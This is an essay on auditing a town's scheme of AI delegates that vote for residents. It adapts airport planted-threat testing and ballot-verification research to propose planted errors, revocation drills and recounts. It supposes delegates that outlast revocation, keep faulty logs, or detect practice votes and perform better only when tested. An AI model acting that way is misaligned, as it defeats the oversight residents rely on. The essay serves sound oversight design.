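Many airports already test screeners' attention with planted errors. Their software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, and afterwards shows the screener a message that it was a test. Managers record the share of planted threats that each screener catches. At many airports under European Union rules, a screener whose share is too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

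*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the threats that software had planted in X-ray images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 of these images, they judged 34% unrealistic. For example, a gun might be lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had put the threat in a bag. Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so screeners would probably catch fewer than 88% of real threats.

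Screeners may also miss threats because real ones are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. A principal whose delegate is nearly always right may likewise be less willing to flag a wrong vote.

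Planting more targets makes people more alert, mainly to whatever the tester plants. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants looked for a T or an O among similar letters. One of the two made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of real targets rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that letter, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, which could be chance. An auditor who plants only wrong votes on taxes may likewise teach people to check only tax votes.

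More alert people may also raise more false alarms. The false alarm rate stayed below 2% in Becker and colleagues' simple task, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets increased it. The town's auditor should therefore plant errors rarely, vary the topics of those errors, and count how often people object to correct reports.

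### Planting errors in practice votes

The town can hold a few practice votes each year on draft proposals. They look like real votes but don't count. The auditor should put deliberate errors only in reports of these votes, because a false report of a real vote might lead someone to revoke a good delegate. When residents sign up, they agree to the practice votes and to the possibility of errors in those reports. The auditor corrects each error as soon as the practice vote closes, and the town restores any delegation that someone revoked because of it.

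For this test, the auditor picks 200 people who haven't had the interview, since an interview could make them more attentive. Someone who said plainly at sign-up that she opposes higher parking charges might get a false report that her delegate voted for them. The auditor records whether and when she objects, and asks her afterwards whether she would have rejected that vote. Another 200 people get correct reports for comparison.

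A study of voting machines suggests that few people would notice if their votes were changed. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants voted on a touch screen, which printed a paper ballot for them to check. On every printout, the researchers altered the participant's vote in one of the 13 contests. Of the 91 people who got no extra help, 40% looked at the printout for at least two seconds, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

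People can find such errors when they have to look for them. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum (2022) required participants to compare altered ballots with the list they had voted from, and they made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. So people in Ann Arbor missed errors mostly because they didn't check carefully.

Some prompts helped a great deal. When voters had a written list of candidates and a poll worker asked whether they had carefully reviewed each selection, 18 of 21 reported the error. A sign above the scanner made no clear difference, and 11 of the 30 people who passed it didn't notice it. The voters with lists were following choices the researchers had picked at random, which may have made them unusually careful. The town could test a prompt like the list by showing half of its participants their own stated views next to each reported vote.

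The auditor should also report results separately for important and minor matters. Without prompts, five of the 37 people whose altered contest was prominent, such as the race for governor, identified the change in a survey afterwards, compared with two of the other 54. The numbers are small, but an audit that planted errors only on major issues could easily make people seem more attentive than they are.

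### Revocation drills

In a drill, the auditor asks people to revoke their delegates while the delegates are working on a copy of the town's website. The auditor measures how long each person takes to give the order and how long the delegate keeps acting afterward. At the start, the delegate should have working credentials, a request waiting for an answer, and other agents running on its behalf, since any of these can outlast a revocation. The auditor should take the times from the website's records, because a faulty delegate may also keep faulty logs.

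An average can hide a serious failure. If 99 delegates stop within a minute and one continues for ten hours, the average is about seven minutes. The auditor should therefore publish the longest time and the number of delegates that missed the limit.

A few successful drills don't show that the failure rate is low. If 20 delegates all stop in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The auditor would need about 300 successful drills in a row to rule out a failure rate above 1%. Software can run most of these drills, and human participants are needed mainly to test whether people can find the revoke button. Some drills should take place at night or while the server that issues credentials is offline.

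### Recounting the decisions

The auditor then recounts each decision without the delegated votes, as Kling and colleagues did for the German Pirate Party. To estimate how people would have voted without a delegate, the auditor also asks the interview sample about a particular proposal.

| Votes counted | Cycle lane (yes–no) | Library hours (yes–no) |
|---|---|---|
| All votes, as cast | 4,800–5,200, fails | 4,700–5,300, fails |
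| Direct votes only | 1,600–1,400, passes | 1,400–1,600, fails |
| Direct votes plus what principals wanted | 4,550–5,450, fails | 5,400–4,600, passes |

The simple recount makes it look as if delegates overturned the residents' choice on the cycle lane, when they had actually carried it out. It doesn't change the result of the vote on library hours, even though the delegates defeated a proposal that most residents wanted. With 400 interviews, the estimate for the library could be wrong by about 340 votes either way, but an error of that size would still leave a majority in favour.

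The estimate also assumes that all 7,000 principals would have voted. Asking them won't settle this, because people exaggerate how often they vote. Bernhard and colleagues cite research in which 38% to 45% of non-voters falsely said they had voted.

### One audit worked through

Suppose 80 of the 400 people interviewed, or 20%, reject at least one vote their delegate cast. Suppose also that the town's records show 3% of all principals revoked during the same period and, for simplicity, that nobody corrected a delegate in any other way. Then at most 15% of misrepresented principals acted (3 ÷ 20), because some of those who revoked may not have been misrepresented. Allowing for sampling error in the interviews, this upper limit could be anywhere from 13% to 19%.

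In the practice votes, 30 of the 200 people with planted errors notice them (15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%). Of these 30, 24 (80%) object before the practice poll closes. In the drills, 285 of 300 delegates (95%) stop within the town's time limit. Multiplying the three rates gives 11% (0.15 × 0.80 × 0.95), so people would get about one in nine misrepresentations corrected in time.

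One of the 15% figures is the chance of noticing a single wrong vote, and the other is the largest possible share of misrepresented people who revoked. If a typical misrepresented person had three wrong votes and a 15% chance of noticing each, 39% would notice at least one (1 − 0.85³). Since at most 15% revoked, most of those who noticed in that case did not revoke. The auditor should ask them why. They may have found revoking too much trouble, or they may have thought one wrong vote wasn't worth losing a useful delegate.

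On these figures, only about 8% of all principals (39% of 20%) have noticed a vote they would reject. If everyone else is content, approval of the scheme could still reach 92%.

In the Ann Arbor study too, voters' comfort was a poor sign that they had checked their ballots. Twelve participants wrote that a paper record reassured them or that they would be comfortable voting only on paper, but only three of them had noticed that their own paper ballot was wrong. In the Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots*, 25 of 35 participants preferred ballot-marking machines to marking ballots by hand. That preference may be reasonable, but it doesn't show that they would catch an altered vote. The town's auditor should ask about approval at the start of the interview and again after people have seen their delegate's votes.

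### What could mislead the auditor

People who agree to take part in an audit may be more attentive than others. Suppose 30% of principals are attentive and notice a quarter of planted errors, while the rest notice 5%. The true rate is 11%, but if attentive people make up half of those who take part, the audit will measure a rate of 15%. Asking for consent when people sign up, and then choosing participants at random, reduces this problem. The auditor can also check whether participants open their ordinary reports more often than people who refused.

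People who know about the test may be more careful, so the measured rate is more likely to be too high than too low. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports that in a real polling place, half of the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots, and the others spent an average of 3.9 seconds on 18 contests. So the low rate of checking in Ann Arbor was probably not just due to the election being a mock one.

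People who have changed their minds cause the opposite error, because a delegate that followed their old view will seem to have misrepresented them. Repeating the interview doesn't help if they give the new answer both times. The auditor should hold the first interview within a few days of the vote and ask about anything that has changed since. Low and colleagues suggest having Habermolt users say whether the agent was wrong or they have changed their mind, which would help here too.

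Suppliers may also prepare for the test. Screeners recognise some planted images because they look artificial, and a supplier's software could recognise practice votes if nobody had campaigned on or written about them. It could then write unusually clear reports for those votes. The town should use genuine draft proposals, spread the tests over the year, and send all reports from its own server, where the auditor can insert errors without telling the supplier. If practice reports are consistently clearer than real ones, the auditor should discard the results.

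### Who should run the audit, and when to suspend a scheme

Neither the supplier nor the office that runs the scheme should audit it, because both would benefit from a good result. The US agency that screens air passengers used undercover testers to test its own staff. In *Aviation Security*, Government Accountability Office testimony to the Senate, Grover (2016) said that an independent contractor's tests indicated that the agency's figures probably overstated its screeners' performance. Grover also said that some airports had failed to submit required data from other tests.

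Finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that the agency's inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses for correction since 2015, and none had been formally resolved by September 2018. In some cases the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible.

The town should therefore hire an independent auditor on a fixed term, with funding that neither the supplier nor the town office can cut. The auditor should not need approval from either to publish the results, which should include margins of error, the number of people who refused to take part, and separate figures for each model and version. A named person should be responsible for fixing each fault by a set deadline.

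Some results should lead the town to suspend all or part of the scheme immediately. If delegates keep voting after the time limit for revocation, the town should stop those delegates until the supplier has fixed the fault. If a supplier interferes with the tests, the town should suspend all of that supplier's agents. If the interviews show that delegates probably reversed a decision, as with the library, residents should vote on that decision again themselves. A low rate of noticing matters less if delegates are rarely wrong, so the town should judge it together with the rate of misrepresentation.

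Between audits, the town has to rely on complaints, and even a serious fault may produce very few. Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many complaints an altered election would generate, and the same method can be applied to the town. Suppose a fault changes 118 votes from no to yes. If people notice and correct 15% of them, the town receives 18 complaints. The remaining 100 wrong votes are still enough to cancel a 200-vote lead for no, because each one takes a vote from no and adds one to yes.

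An alarm set at 50 complaints would miss this fault. An alarm set at ten would catch it, but would also go off after every vote if 0.3% of the 7,000 principals, or 21 people, complained by mistake each time. The town could investigate after a small number of complaints and require stronger evidence before suspending the scheme.

Statistics can't determine where to set these limits, because the choice depends on whether people care more about turnout or about delegates not voting against their wishes. Suspending the scheme takes delegates away from the 80% of people whose delegates made no serious mistake, and many of those people might not vote otherwise. Continuing it exposes the other 20% to more votes they would reject.

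The town must also decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose it requires principals to notice at least 12% of planted errors. The measured rate of 15% meets this standard, but the true rate could be as low as 10%. The town could let the scheme continue until someone proves it has failed, or suspend it until someone proves it works. Residents or their elected council should make that choice before seeing any results. If residents vote on it, they should do so without their delegates.
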